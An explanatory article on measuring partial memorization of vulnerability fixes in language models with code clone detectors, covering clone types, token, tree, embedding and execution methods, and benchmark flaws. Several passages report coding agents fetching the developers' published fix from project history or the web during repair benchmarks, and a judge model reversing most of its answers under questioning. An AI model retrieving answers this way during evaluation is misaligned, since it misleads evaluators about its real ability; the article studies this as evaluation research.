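# Using code clone detection to measure partial memorization of vulnerability fixes

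## Vulnerability fixes, memorization and code clones

Code clone detection is the automated search for similar pieces of source code. Software engineers first built clone detectors to find copied and pasted code. Large language models now repair security flaws in real software, and researchers use clone detection to estimate how much of a repair comes from a fix in the model's training data. This matters because researchers test these models largely on old flaws whose fixes are public. A model that repeats a published fix will do well on such a test but may still fail on a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

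### How developers write and publish a fix

A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit, and a vulnerability fix is the source code change that removes it. The following invented C function copies `len` bytes from `src` into a message's buffer, a stretch of memory with room for `cap` bytes, and then does some bookkeeping.

```c
int store(struct msg *m, size_t cap, const char *src, size_t len)
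{
    char *dst = m->data;
    memcpy(dst, src, len);
    m->len = len;
    m->dirty = 1;
    update_sum(m, len);
    return 0;
}
```

The function is 60 tokens long, a token being the smallest unit of code that a compiler reads: a name, a number, an operator, a punctuation mark. It receives the buffer's capacity and never uses it, so an attacker who sends a message longer than `cap` can overwrite whatever lies in memory after the buffer. The developers' fix adds one line of ten tokens, which returns an error code before the copy happens:

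```diff
     char *dst = m->data;
+    if (len > cap) return -1;
     memcpy(dst, src, len);
```

Developers write patches in this form, with a plus sign before each added line, a minus sign before each removed line, and a few unchanged lines for context. *The Uniqueness of Changes* (Ray, Nagappan and colleagues, 2015) defines a hunk as a run of added and deleted lines separated from the next by unchanged code. The patch above has one hunk, but a patch can have many, spread over several files. The version that a project's own developers published is called the developer patch, or the gold patch in many benchmarks.

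Real fixes often look like this one. *Not Just Any Example* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) sorts 3,816 security patches for C and C++ programs by their main approach, and 53.9% of them check a condition and reject the operation if it fails. One of the paper's cases, a buffer overflow in the Linux kernel's eCryptfs file system, has almost the same repair as the invented function.

Open-source developers record each change as a commit in the project's public history. The US National Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of known flaws, often links to the commit that fixed a flaw, so many fixes are publicly matched to the flaws they repair. *Automated Detection of Configuration-Specific Security Vulnerabilities via Patch Analysis* (2026) reports that following such links to GitHub yielded 12,392 distinct patches.

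Model developers train on commits and pull requests, which can include vulnerability fixes. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a code model whose training data included 74 million commits from 140,000 GitHub repositories. The model was given each commit's message and some files from the repository, and had to predict which files changed and how. When the commit is a security fix, this is very close to the task on which a repair benchmark will later test the model. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes similarly converting pull requests, the changes that developers submit for review, into problem descriptions paired with the edits that solved them.

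Some developers exclude benchmark repositories from their training data. The data in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) include merged pull requests and the full histories of 6,550 repositories, but leave out every repository that appears in any of five named benchmarks. None of the five specializes in vulnerability repair, so the filter would remove a security benchmark's projects only if they also appear in one of those five.

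### Memorization, partial memorization and contamination

Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or answers are in a model's training data. *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands* (2025) gives the usual reason to expect it in this field, which is that researchers eventually publish their benchmarks and newer models are then likely to train on them. Contamination is a property of the data and does not imply memorization, since a model may have been trained on a fix once among billions of words and be unable to reproduce any of it.

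Memorization is a property of the model's output: the model reproduces specific training content because it trained on that content. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, give a formal definition. Let *f* be the model, *f(p)* its output for a prompt *p*, and *D* the training data. A string *s* is memorized if

∃ *p* : *s* ∈ *f(p)* and *s* ∈ *D*

or in words, if some prompt makes the model produce *s*, and *s* is also in the training data. They add that *s* should be long, since otherwise variable names and boilerplate would count. They also avoid the fuzzy matching that earlier researchers had used on prose, because programming languages force certain sequences on everyone and a loose match would flag those.

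Neither half of the formula includes a cause. This hardly matters for a string of several hundred tokens, because nobody writes the same several hundred tokens by accident, but it matters a great deal for a ten-token check, which two people could write identically by chance.

The formula also misses a fix that the model reproduces with slight changes. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term approximate memorization for output that resembles training data through paraphrase, variation or partial overlap. One way to detect it is to count the edits needed to turn the output into the original, divide by length, and call the pair a match if the result is below a chosen threshold. In this sense, partial memorization of a fix covers two different situations. A model may reproduce one hunk out of three and work out the rest, or it may reproduce the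 whole fix with new names and a different error message.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a possible case of partial memorization. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a language model with tools for reading files and running commands), wrote a fix for a flaw in the image library OpenEXR. It put the same check in the same place as the developers had, with the same return value. It also added a comment, worded the error message differently, and changed a loop bound in a second hunk that the developer patch does not have. The model may have remembered the check, but a reader could not tell from the two patches alone.

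Xiong and colleagues describe one definition, counterfactual memorization, that does address the cause. Content counts as memorized if a model that trained on it reproduces it and a model that did not train on it fails to. Testing this requires a second model, which is expensive. They also report that repetition in the training data makes memorization more likely. Security fixes do repeat, because maintainers copy the same fix into older releases of a program. This happens so often that Liu and colleagues had to group these equivalent patches before they could count anything.

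### The four clone types

Clone researchers already had terms for altered copies. A clone is a piece of code similar to another under some stated definition of similarity. The definition has to be stated because researchers have never agreed on one, as Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) point out in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*. Researchers conventionally divide clones into four types. Type-1 clones are identical apart from layout and comments. Type-2 clones may also differ in names and in literal values such as numbers and strings. Type-3 clones may also have statements added, removed or changed. Type-4 clones do the same job in different syntax.

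Suppose five models repair the invented function. Their answers, again invented, appear below with the unpatched function for comparison.

| Answer | Code at the point of repair | Relation to the developer patch |
|---|---|---|
| New comment | `if (len > cap) return -1; /* too long */` | Type-1 |
| Renamed variables | `if (n > max) return -1;` with `n` and `max` throughout the function | Type-2 |
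| Braces and a log call | `if (len > cap) { log_error("too long"); return -1; }` | Type-3 |
| Opposite condition | `if (len <= cap) { /* copy, bookkeeping, return 0 */ } else { return -1; }` | Type-4 |
| Truncation | `if (len > cap) len = cap;` | Closes the hole, behaves differently |
| Unpatched function | no check | Still vulnerable |

The truncating answer never writes past the end of the buffer, so an attack that crashed the original program will no longer crash it. But it stores the first part of an oversized message and reports success, whereas the developer patch rejects the message. Both choices are common. Liu and colleagues found several recurring patterns, including one in which projects either reject an excessive length or cap it.

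*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes two real fixes for a crash in PHP's `range()` function, which occurred on certain mixtures of argument types. The developer patch corrected the check for those types, and a legitimate call such as `range(9.9, '0')` still returned a list of numbers. A more defensive patch also stopped the crash and passed the project's existing tests, but the same call now produced an error.

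The truncating answer is textually closer to the developer patch than the Type-4 answer is, and it opens with the same six tokens as the patch. A small fix can easily resemble the patch in text but not in behaviour, or the reverse.

The table includes the unpatched function because it also resembles the patched one, since the fix kept all 60 of its tokens. Every answer has this resemblance whether or not it reproduces the fix, so a comparison of whole functions has to distinguish it from resemblance in the fix itself.

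Researchers mostly agree on how to define Type-1 and Type-2 clones, although Yang and colleagues require Type-1 clones to match in comments and spacing as well. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) calls Type-3 and Type-4 "fuzzy" because researchers disagree about how similar two pieces of code must be to qualify. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul trace part of the confusion to competing definitions. In 1993, Carter and colleagues described a Type-3 clone as code with small changes that adapt it to a new function, and a Type-4 clone as code that does the same thing, regardless of how it looks. The 2009 definitions by Roy and colleagues, which later work often cites, require a Type-4 clone to have different syntax but don't limit how many statements may change in a Type-3 clone.

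The answer with the opposite condition falls into this gap. Type-4 seems right if one compares only the lines that deal with the length, because their test and structure are different. But nearly all the statements in the whole functions are the same, so Type-3 seems at least as good when comparing those. The truncating answer fits either definition of Type-3 even though it behaves differently, since neither definition requires the two pieces of code to do the same thing.

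BigCloneBench, a large collection of labelled Java code for scoring clone detectors, divides the disputed zone between Type-3 and Type-4 clones into bands by syntactic similarity. *Towards Automating Precision Studies of Clone Detectors* (2018) lists pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 as "very strongly" Type-3, those from 0.7 up to 0.9 as "strongly" Type-3, and those from 0.5 up to 0.7 as "moderately" Type-3. Weak Type-3 and Type-4 pairs share a single band below 0.5. These cut-offs are conventions, and a study that used others would report a different amount of partial copying from the same patches.

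Type-4 clones are also hard to identify because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same thing, which follows from Rice's theorem in computability theory. In practice, researchers run both pieces of code on a set of inputs and compare the results, which establishes equivalence only on those inputs.

### Why a model's fix may resemble the developer patch

Suppose a model returns exactly the same line the developers wrote, `if (len > cap) return -1;`. It may have memorized the line. It may also have arrived at the same fix on its own because the problem allows few others, which is independent convergence. Or it may have found the published fix while working on the task, which is retrieval.

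Programmers may well write the same short piece of code independently. *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* (Gabel and Su, 2010) measured how much of each of 6,000 open-source projects could be assembled from sequences that also occur elsewhere in a corpus of 420 million lines. In the median C project, 63% of the tokens lay in a six-token sequence with an exact match elsewhere, and 98% did when variable and function names were ignored. For 20-token sequences, the figures were 7.8% and 59.5%. By 77 tokens, almost nothing matched. A ten-token check is near the short end of that range, where matches are common, and there is far more public code to match now than in 2010.

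Code changes repeat, as code itself does. Liu and colleagues found the same edit, from `>` to `>=`, in security patches for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, the analysis tool radare2 and a Linux watchdog driver, though it served a different purpose in the driver than in the other two. Ray and colleagues classed 87% of changes in Linux as unique, but their tool looked for matches of at least 50 tokens in a row, so it would count a one-line check as a repeat only if the code around it matched too.

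Models also converge on the same code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that a model without extra training on a set of Python functions still completed 1.2% of them almost word for word, compared with 1.6% for the model with that training.

Some vulnerabilities can be fixed in more than one way. Among the out-of-bounds errors that Liu and colleagues examined, one project rejected the bad index, another enlarged the table by one entry so that the index became valid, and a third corrected the search that had produced the index. A match with the developers' fix is stronger evidence of memorization when they had real alternatives, and stronger still when it extends to details that don't affect whether the fix works, such as the wording of a comment.

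Even when a patch's comments match those in the original fix, the model may have retrieved the fix rather than memorized it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) presents a run in which an agent had to fix a bug in the web framework Django. The agent searched the project's history, found the commit that later fixed the bug, and wrote an identical patch, including the explanatory comments. Anyone who saw only the finished patch would have had strong reason to suspect memorization.

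Agents can also look up existing fixes when they are tested on vulnerability benchmarks. Le and colleagues observed one agent fetching the published fix for a flaw in the Go package xz from the web, and another finding an earlier fix in a project's history and following it almost line for line. Six of the 13 benchmarks and datasets they surveyed include the full project history, with later fixes. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that two models opened the commit containing the developer patch in roughly 5% of tasks on SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of general programming tasks. Investigators can find evidence of retrieval in the log of the agent's commands, but memorization and convergence leave no such record.

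A similarity score compares two pieces of code, and the ten tokens of the check are the same whether the model remembered them, worked them out or looked them up, so the score alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches closely resemble the developer patches, but they acknowledge that the training data of proprietary models is unknown and that their measurements cannot identify exactly what a model memorized. They used SEC-bench, one of the six collections that Le and colleagues list as shipping the full history. Unless that history was absent from their runs, agents could have looked up some of the closely matching patches in it.

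## What each kind of clone detector can see in a small fix

A clone detector converts each of two pieces of code into a simpler form, such as a list of lines or a tree, and measures how similar the results are. The form determines which differences affect the score. If it leaves out variable names, for example, a copy with renamed variables scores the same as an exact copy. Most detectors were designed to find copied functions in large programs, and a ten-token security check is much smaller than a typical function.

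| Family | What it compares | Clone types it can find | Cost | Works on incomplete code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and lines | Lines in a standard layout | Type-1, and Types 2 and 3 with the right settings | Low | Usually |
| Tokens | Names, numbers and symbols | Types 1 to 3 | Low | Yes |
| Syntax trees | Grammatical structure | Types 1 to 3 | Moderate | If the parser tolerates errors |
| Dependence graphs | Links between statements | Types 1 to 3, some Type-4 | High | Rarely |
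| Learned embeddings | Vectors from a neural network | Potentially all four | One model run per piece of code | Yes |
| Language models as judges | The text of both pieces | Potentially all four | One model run per pair | Yes |
| Execution | Results on the same inputs | Any pair that behaves alike, including Type-4 | Up to minutes per pair | No |

### Lines of text

The simplest detectors compare lines. Simian looks for runs of identical lines and by default ignores any run shorter than six. An inserted line splits a run in two. In the invented function, the fix leaves three matching lines above it and six below, so a comparison of the patched and unpatched versions would report only the six lines below, none of which the fix changed.

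NiCad, which Roy and Cordy (2008) introduced in *NICAD*, tolerates such gaps. It first parses the source, extracts every function or block, removes the comments and prints what remains in a standard layout, so code that differs only in brace placement becomes identical. As *The NiCad Clone Detector* (Cordy and Roy, 2011) describes, the tool then finds the longest sequence of lines that occurs in both fragments in the same order, with or without other lines in between. It reports a clone if the share of lines outside that sequence is within a chosen limit. By default it reports results at limits of 0, 10, 20 and 30%.

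The layout can also split a statement over several lines, so a small change affects only some of those lines. Roy and Cordy show this with the opening lines of three C loops. The first two count with `i` up to a limit of 10, but one starts at 0 and the other at 1. The third counts with `j`, from 2 up to a limit of 100.

A plain line comparison treats all three loops as different, while a token comparison that ignores names and numbers treats them as the same. NiCad prints each loop as four lines (the word `for`, the starting value, the condition and the increment). The first two loops share three of the four lines, or 75%, while the third shares only one line with each of the others. At a similarity threshold of 70%, only the first two loops are clones. Roy and Cordy wanted this result because they were looking for code that someone had copied and then lightly edited.

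Suppose NiCad prints the invented check as two lines, one for the condition and one for the `return`. The patched function then has 11 lines, nine of which also appear in the vulnerable function. The two versions differ in 18% of lines, so NiCad would report the vulnerable function as a clone of the patched one at the 20% and 30% limits.

NiCad can also rename variables before it compares. "Blind" renaming turns every name into `X`, while "consistent" renaming gives each name its own number, so two uses of the same variable still match. Either would find the answer with renamed variables. But Roy and Cordy warn that normalization creates false matches. If a tool reduces the call `foo(len, sum)` to `id(id, id)`, every call with two arguments looks the same. The comparison would then miss a fix that replaces an unsafe function with a safer one that takes the same arguments.

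A tool that replaces all numbers with one symbol also cannot distinguish a wrong constant from the right one. Shen and colleagues, for example, describe a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, caused by a wrong constant in a condition.

### Counting shared tokens

Token-based detectors skip the layout problem by splitting the code into its smallest units. SourcererCC, which Sajnani, Saini and colleagues (2015) present in *SourcererCC*, treats a block of code as a bag of tokens: it records how often each token occurs and ignores the order. For blocks *A* and *B*, the score is

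overlap(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / max(|*A*|, |*B*|)

or the number of shared tokens divided by the size of the larger block. Sajnani and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 in their tests.

The method is fast enough for very large collections. SourcererCC sorts each block's tokens from rarest to most common and indexes only the rarest few. If two ten-token blocks share at least seven tokens, at least one token must be among the four rarest in both, so the tool can skip any pair without such a token. Sajnani and colleagues searched 250 million lines of Java on one workstation in about four and a half days.

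The table below shows the formula's results for the answers from the previous section and two further cases. Every token counts, including punctuation. The second column compares each whole function with the patched function, which has 70 tokens. The third compares the ten tokens of the developer patch with only the tokens that each answer added, and the fourth does the same after replacing all names with the same symbol.

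| Answer | Whole function | Added tokens | Added tokens, names normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| New comment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Renamed variables | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Braces and a log call | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Opposite condition | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Truncation | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Unpatched function | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Same line from an independent author | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
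| `if (depth > limit) return -1;` in another program | n/a | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A detector that compares whole functions classifies every answer as a clone. Even the unpatched function shares 60 of 70 tokens with the patched one and scores 0.86, well above the threshold of 0.7. In general, a function of *F* tokens scores *F* / (*F* + *A*) against a version with *A* tokens added, so the invented function could gain 25 tokens and still match its original version. In a function of 600 tokens, which is not unusual, a ten-token fix would leave the unpatched version with a score of 0.98, and a perfect copy of the fix could raise that by less than 0.02. The truncating answer behaves differently from the developer patch, but it has the highest whole-function score of any answer that changes the code itself.

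Comparing only the added tokens removes this effect and spreads out the scores, but the ranking is still odd. The truncating answer shares 7 of its 10 tokens with the developer patch and just reaches the threshold. The answer with the log call contains the whole patch but falls below it, because the extra tokens enlarge the denominator. The answer with the opposite condition shares 9 of 15 tokens with the patch. Removing the optional braces around its `return` would raise this to 9 of 13, or 0.69, without changing how the program runs.

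A bag of tokens also ignores order. The line `if (cap > len) return -1;` has the same ten tokens as the developer patch and scores 1.0, but it rejects every message smaller than the buffer and accepts oversized ones.

Normalizing names raises the renamed answer's score from 0.80 to 1.0, as an auditor looking for disguised copies would want. It also raises the score of a recursion depth check in an unrelated program from 0.80 to 1.0. Because the two score the same both with and without normalization, no threshold on this measure can accept the renamed copy and exclude the unrelated check.

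These results depend on what counts as a token. SourcererCC counts keywords, names and literal values but not operators. The developer's check then has five tokens (`if`, `len`, `cap`, `return`, `1`), the score for the answer with the opposite condition rises to 5/6, or 0.83, and the score for the renamed answer falls to 3/5. The unpatched function still scores 0.86, now 31/36. SourcererCC could not detect the change from `>` to `>=` that Liu and colleagues found in several projects' security patches, because the two versions differ only in an operator.

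Shen and colleagues argue that a hunk does not fully characterize a patch, because its effect depends on the surrounding code, so they designed DiffBLEU to compare the changed lines along with only the relevant part of their context. An auditor could instead compare the added lines alone and accept the noise.

### Minimum sizes

With their usual settings, most detectors would never compare the added lines, because there are too few of them. Roy and Cordy write that every tool has some kind of "minimal clone", the smallest piece of code worth examining, and that for C they often use blocks of at least six lines. The limit saves time and keeps trivial matches out of the results. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* gives typical minimums of 6 to 15 lines or 30 to 100 tokens, and adds that very small clones are often spurious.

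Sajnani and colleagues compared five tools on real clones, with a minimum clone size of six lines for SourcererCC and NiCad and 50 tokens for CCFinderX, Deckard and iClones. CCFinderX also required at least 12 different kinds of token. The invented check is one line long and has fewer than 12 tokens, so it falls below all of these limits. The function around it meets them all, so these tools would report only the whole-function comparison, in which the surrounding code outweighs the check.

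Published accuracy figures come from code above these limits. In one test, Sajnani and colleagues ran SourcererCC on artificial copies of Java, C and C# functions, each with one typical edit, and it found every Type-1, Type-2 and Type-3 copy. The smallest copies had 15 lines and 100 tokens, ten times the length of the check, so the result may not hold for a short hunk.

An auditor can lower the minimum clone size, but the minimum exists because programmers often write the same few tokens independently, as Gabel and Su found.

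### Fingerprints and tiles

Plagiarism detectors for student programs have a purpose closer to that of a memorization audit, because teachers also want to know whether a resemblance comes from copying. MOSS, a widely used service, relies on a method that Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003) describe in *Winnowing*. It works in four steps:

1. Remove irrelevant features such as spaces, and replace all variable names with one symbol.
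2. Take every overlapping string of *k* characters and convert it to a number, called a hash.
3. Slide a window over *w* consecutive hashes at a time and keep the smallest hash in each window. These are the document's fingerprints.
4. Look for fingerprints that occur in more than one document.

The smallest hash in one window is usually the smallest in the next, so the method keeps only a small share of the hashes. Two documents that share a string of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters are guaranteed to share a fingerprint, and a shared string of fewer than *k* characters will never produce a match. With *k* = 5 and *w* = 4, as in the paper's small example, the method finds every match of eight characters or more. In their experiments on web pages, Schleimer and colleagues used *k* = 50 and *w* = 100, which guarantees finding every match of 149 characters or more.

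After step 1, the invented check becomes `if(V>V)return-1;`, which is 16 characters. Whether MOSS could match it depends on *k*. Schleimer and colleagues recommend setting *k* above the length of common idioms. They report from informal trials that matches at a suitable *k* are likely to be copies, and that a slightly smaller *k* produces many obvious false positives. A bounds check followed by an error return is a common idiom in C, so a *k* chosen this way would exclude it.

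MOSS can also ignore code that every student was given. The teacher submits that code separately, and the service discards any fingerprint that also appears in it. An auditor could submit the unpatched function in the same way, so that only strings with some of the new code would remain and the old code would no longer swamp the fix. If *k* is longer than the check, each remaining string also includes some of the old code next to the check, so a match would show that two answers have the same check in the same place.

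JPlag takes a different approach, which Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen (2002) set out in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*. It converts each program into a string of structural tokens such as "begin method" or "assign" and ignores all names. It then finds the longest stretch that two programs share, marks it as a tile, and repeats the search on the unmarked tokens until no stretch of the minimum length remains. The similarity is

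sim(*A*, *B*) = 2 × (tokens covered by tiles) / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

Tiles can match in any order, so moving a function to another part of the file does not hide a copy. A tile must have at least nine tokens, and JPlag's tokens are coarse. Prechelt and colleagues show a ten-line Java program that becomes 12 tokens. A bounds check would become only a few tokens, too few to form a tile on its own.

JPlag's evaluation tests whether it can tell copied programs from similar ones written independently. In two sets of student programs averaging over 230 lines, JPlag found all the copied pairs and flagged no others. Another exercise, multiplying permutations, took 43 lines on average and left students little choice in how to write the code. Six of its 1,770 pairs were copies. JPlag found 67% of them with a precision of 36%, which corresponds to four copied pairs and seven independent ones. Seven mistakes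 among 1,764 independent pairs is a low error rate, but because copying was rare, most of the flagged pairs were independent. A one-line check is far shorter than these programs and often leaves its author even less choice.

### Syntax trees and dependence graphs

A syntax tree records how the parts of a program fit together. The tree for `if (len > cap) return -1;` has seven nodes. The `if` is at the top, with the comparison and the `return` below it. The comparison has `len` and `cap` below it, and the `return` has the minus sign below it, with the `1` below that.

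Deckard, a well-known tree-based detector, counts how many nodes of each kind occur in a subtree (one `if`, one comparison, one `return` and so on) and treats the counts as a vector, rather than comparing trees directly. It then uses a form of hashing to group nearby vectors. Names do not affect the counts, so the renamed check has the same vector as the original, but so does the unrelated check on recursion depth. Adding the check to a whole function changes a few counts by one each, so the patched and unpatched vectors remain close together. In the tests by Sajnani and colleagues, Deckard took 72 minutes on a million lines of code, compared with 90 seconds for SourcererCC.

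Tree edit distance is a more exact measure. It is the smallest number of nodes that one must insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other. Inoue (2026), in *Impact of Identifier Names and Syntactic Similarity on LLM-Based Type-4 Clone Detection*, converts the distance δ into a score between 0 and 1:

TSED = max(1 − δ / (nodes in the larger tree), 0)

Applied to the simplified seven-node tree, this measure separates the answers better than token overlap does:

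- The renamed check needs two relabelled nodes and scores 1 − 2/7, or 0.71.
- The check with the log call needs four new nodes, for a total of 11, and scores 0.64.
- The truncating answer has an assignment in place of the `return`, which takes four edits, and scores 0.43.

Truncation matched the developer patch on tokens because it reuses the same names and punctuation, but its second half has a different structure. The measure still doesn't test correctness. Changing `>` to `<` is one edit and scores 0.86, higher than any of the three, but the resulting check fails to stop the attack. When whole functions are compared, the fix again has little effect on the score, because it adds only seven nodes to a tree of several dozen.

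Program dependence graphs discard even more of the syntax. Each statement is a node. A data link connects the statement that sets a value to a statement that uses it, and a control link connects a condition to the statements whose execution depends on it. The developer's check adds two nodes, the condition and its `return`, but many links, because all five statements after the check now run only if the length is acceptable. The answer with the opposite condition has nearly the same graph despite its different syntax. The truncating answer's graph differs more, because its copy runs regardless of the length.

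A dependence graph is well suited to showing what a check controls, but comparing graphs takes a lot of computation. To find shared parts of two graphs, a tool has to solve a version of subgraph matching, for which no efficient general method is known. The tool also needs at least a complete function to build the graphs, but a tolerant parser can build a partial tree from a fragment. NiCad's parsers, for example, allow minor syntax errors.

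### CodeBLEU

CodeBLEU combines several of these ideas in one number. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, developed it to score generated code against a reference solution, so a high score was meant as a sign of quality and not of copying. The formula is

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weight + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df

where the four weights add up to 1 and are often 0.25 each.

*BLEU* comes from machine translation. For each length from one to four tokens, it computes the share of the candidate's token sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and reduces the result if the candidate is shorter than the reference.

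*BLEU_weight* looks only at single tokens and gives language keywords such as `if` and `return` five times the weight of other tokens.

*Match_ast* is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate. Ren and colleagues first drop the leaves of the trees, so names don't affect the score.

*Match_df* is the share of the reference's data-flow links that also occur in the candidate. Each link records where a variable's value comes from. Variables are renamed in order of appearance before the comparison.

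Ren and colleagues work through a Java example in which the candidate has a wrong type, a wrong variable name, a changed constant and a missing brace. The candidate scores 75.43 on BLEU and 74.91 on the weighted version. The parser still builds a usable tree despite the missing brace, and the candidate matches 13 of 21 subtrees (61.90) and two of three data-flow links (66.67). The average of the four scores is 69.73.

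The four parts of CodeBLEU can disagree about a small fix. On the added tokens alone, plain BLEU is 0.54 for the truncating answer and only 0.47 for the renamed copy, because no token sequence containing a changed name matches. The weighted part is higher for the renamed copy, which keeps both keywords, at 0.89 compared with 0.79 for the truncating answer. The tree part is also higher for the renamed copy, since renaming changes only the leaves of the tree. The data-flow part has almost nothing to compare, because the check reads two variables and assigns none.

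In another of the paper's examples, two functions meant to compute an average differ only in their last line, where one returns `x` and the other `y`. Their results are completely different, but BLEU is 95.47 and the tree match is 100. Only the data-flow part registers the change. A vulnerability fix can be just as small, and with equal weights, no single part can lower the total by more than 25 points.

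### Embeddings and language models as judges

Learned detectors do not need a hand-written rule for what to ignore. An embedding model is a neural network that converts a piece of code into a vector, a list of numbers, so that code with similar meaning should have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos θ = (*A* · *B*) / (‖*A*‖ ‖*B*‖)

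In Inoue's example, the method names `areEqualDates` and `isSameDay` have no word in common, but their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.73. An embedding-based detector could recognize a renamed or rewritten fix that token overlap misses. It accepts any text, and an auditor can compute each vector once and reuse it in every comparison.

"Similar meaning" usually refers to the purpose of the code as a whole. Researchers often test embeddings on POJ-104, a collection of student solutions to 104 programming problems, where the task is to find other solutions to the same problem. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on information about how programs behave raised one model's retrieval score on this collection from 84.29 to 92.01. A vulnerable function and its repaired version have the same purpose, so a model that is good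 at this task will probably place them close together, which makes the fix hard to detect.

An auditor can also ask a language model to judge whether two pieces of code are clones. With Inoue's prompt, the model answers this question with only "yes" or "no". Unlike an embedding, a judge can follow more specific instructions, such as to ignore the unchanged code and say whether two patches enforce the same limit. It can accept fragments, but it has to run again for every pair.

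Names can distract models used as judges. Inoue tested six models on 2,194 pairs of Java methods, replacing different combinations of method, argument and variable names with placeholders. Method names often made the judgments worse, and the models relied more on names when the two methods had less syntax in common. An auditor looking for disguised fixes would be comparing pairs with little shared syntax, so it makes sense to mask the names first.

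A judge can also change its answer when questioned. *HyClone* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) asked three models from 2024 and 2025 to reconsider their judgments of Python functions. When the researchers openly questioned its answer in the same conversation, DeepSeek-V3 reversed 76% of its judgments, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 16%. The other two models, questioned the same way, changed fewer than 5% of theirs. One model's instability is a reason to fix the prompt in advance and repeat the measurement with a second judge, but it does not discredit the method.

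### Running both programs

The remaining approach is to run the code. HyClone, the detector that Liang and colleagues built, first asks a language model whether two Python functions are equivalent. If the model says no, HyClone checks by execution. The model writes test inputs for each function, giving two sets, *I_a* and *I_b*. HyClone discards inputs that cause a runtime error, runs both functions on both sets, and calculates

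*S_a* = share of inputs in *I_a* on which both functions give the same output

*S_b* = the same share for *I_b*

The pair counts as a clone if both shares are at least 0.8. With 16 inputs, the method found 81% to 85% of the true clones, depending on the model, but only about half of the pairs it reported were true clones. More inputs can help rule out false matches. With GPT-4o-mini, the number of false matches fell from 190 with one input to 102 with 50.

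Both the threshold and the discarding of inputs can hide a security fix. Suppose a Python version of the invented function runs on ten inputs, one of which is an oversized message. The patched and unpatched versions agree on the other nine and score 0.9, which is enough for HyClone to count them as equivalent. If the patched version rejects the oversized message by raising an exception, HyClone drops that input, the only one that distinguishes the two versions, from the patched function's own set.

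*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* describes a more thorough version of the method, in which a coding agent builds a working environment for each function and records return values, exceptions, changed arguments and files written. Exceptions therefore count as behaviour. However, the threshold is again 0.8, chosen to allow for small differences such as one version raising an error where the other returns 0.0. That tolerance is reasonable for judging whether two functions share the same general logic, but in a vulnerability fix, how the code handles one kind of bad input may be the entire change.

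An auditor can correct for this by choosing inputs that test the fix. For the invented function, these would be messages just shorter than the buffer, exactly as long, and one byte longer. The longest message would distinguish the unpatched function from the patched one. It would also expose the truncating answer if the test checks the return value as well as whether the program crashes. The message exactly as long as the buffer would distinguish `>` from `>=`.

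Execution also takes the most time and effort. The agents in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* took about two minutes per sample for Python and five for Rust, and got no conclusive result for roughly a tenth of the functions. A hunk can't run by itself, and most real functions can run only after the agent supplies or imitates the other packages, outside services or larger program state they depend on.

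Running the code on well-chosen inputs can identify a rewritten fix that every textual measure would miss. But any other repair that handles those inputs the same way will also match, including one the model produced without having seen the developer patch. A method is therefore less able to distinguish a remembered fix from any other correct one the more it ignores how the code is written.

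## The benchmarks that score clone detectors, and where they mislead

An auditor choosing between these detectors would probably start with their published accuracy. That accuracy is measured on benchmarks, which are collections of code pairs labeled as clones, sometimes with other pairs labeled as non-clones. In the most popular benchmark, most of the labels on the hardest pairs are wrong. Even on the sound benchmarks, a detector scores higher if it overlooks small edits, and many vulnerability fixes are small edits.

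### Recall and precision

Researchers grade a detector mainly on two figures. If *D* is the set of pairs that the detector reports and *T* is the set of true clones in the code, then

recall = |*D* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|

precision = |*D* ∩ *T*| / |*D*|

Recall is the share of the true clones that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its reports that are true clones.

Computing exact recall requires a complete list of the true clones, which nobody has for a program of realistic size. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* gives the example of Cook, a small program whose 1,244 functions form close to a million pairs. Researchers therefore collect a sample of known clones and measure recall on that. For an early benchmark, Bellon and colleagues spent 77 hours judging 2% of the pairs that six detectors had reported, and collected 4,319 clones. This benchmark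 excludes any clone that all six detectors missed. Krutz and Le avoided this bias by judging 1,536 randomly chosen pairs of functions, but only 66 of them were clones.

Precision is easier to estimate, because it only requires judging a random sample of the detector's reports. Sajnani and colleagues ran SourcererCC on the BigCloneBench code, and it reported two million pairs. Three judges reviewed 390 of them and accepted 355, for a precision of 91%. The rejected pairs looked alike but weren't clones. Some were unrelated functions that used the same library in similar ways, and others were unit tests that checked different behaviour with similar lines. The invented length check and the unrelated recursion-depth check would be another pair like this.

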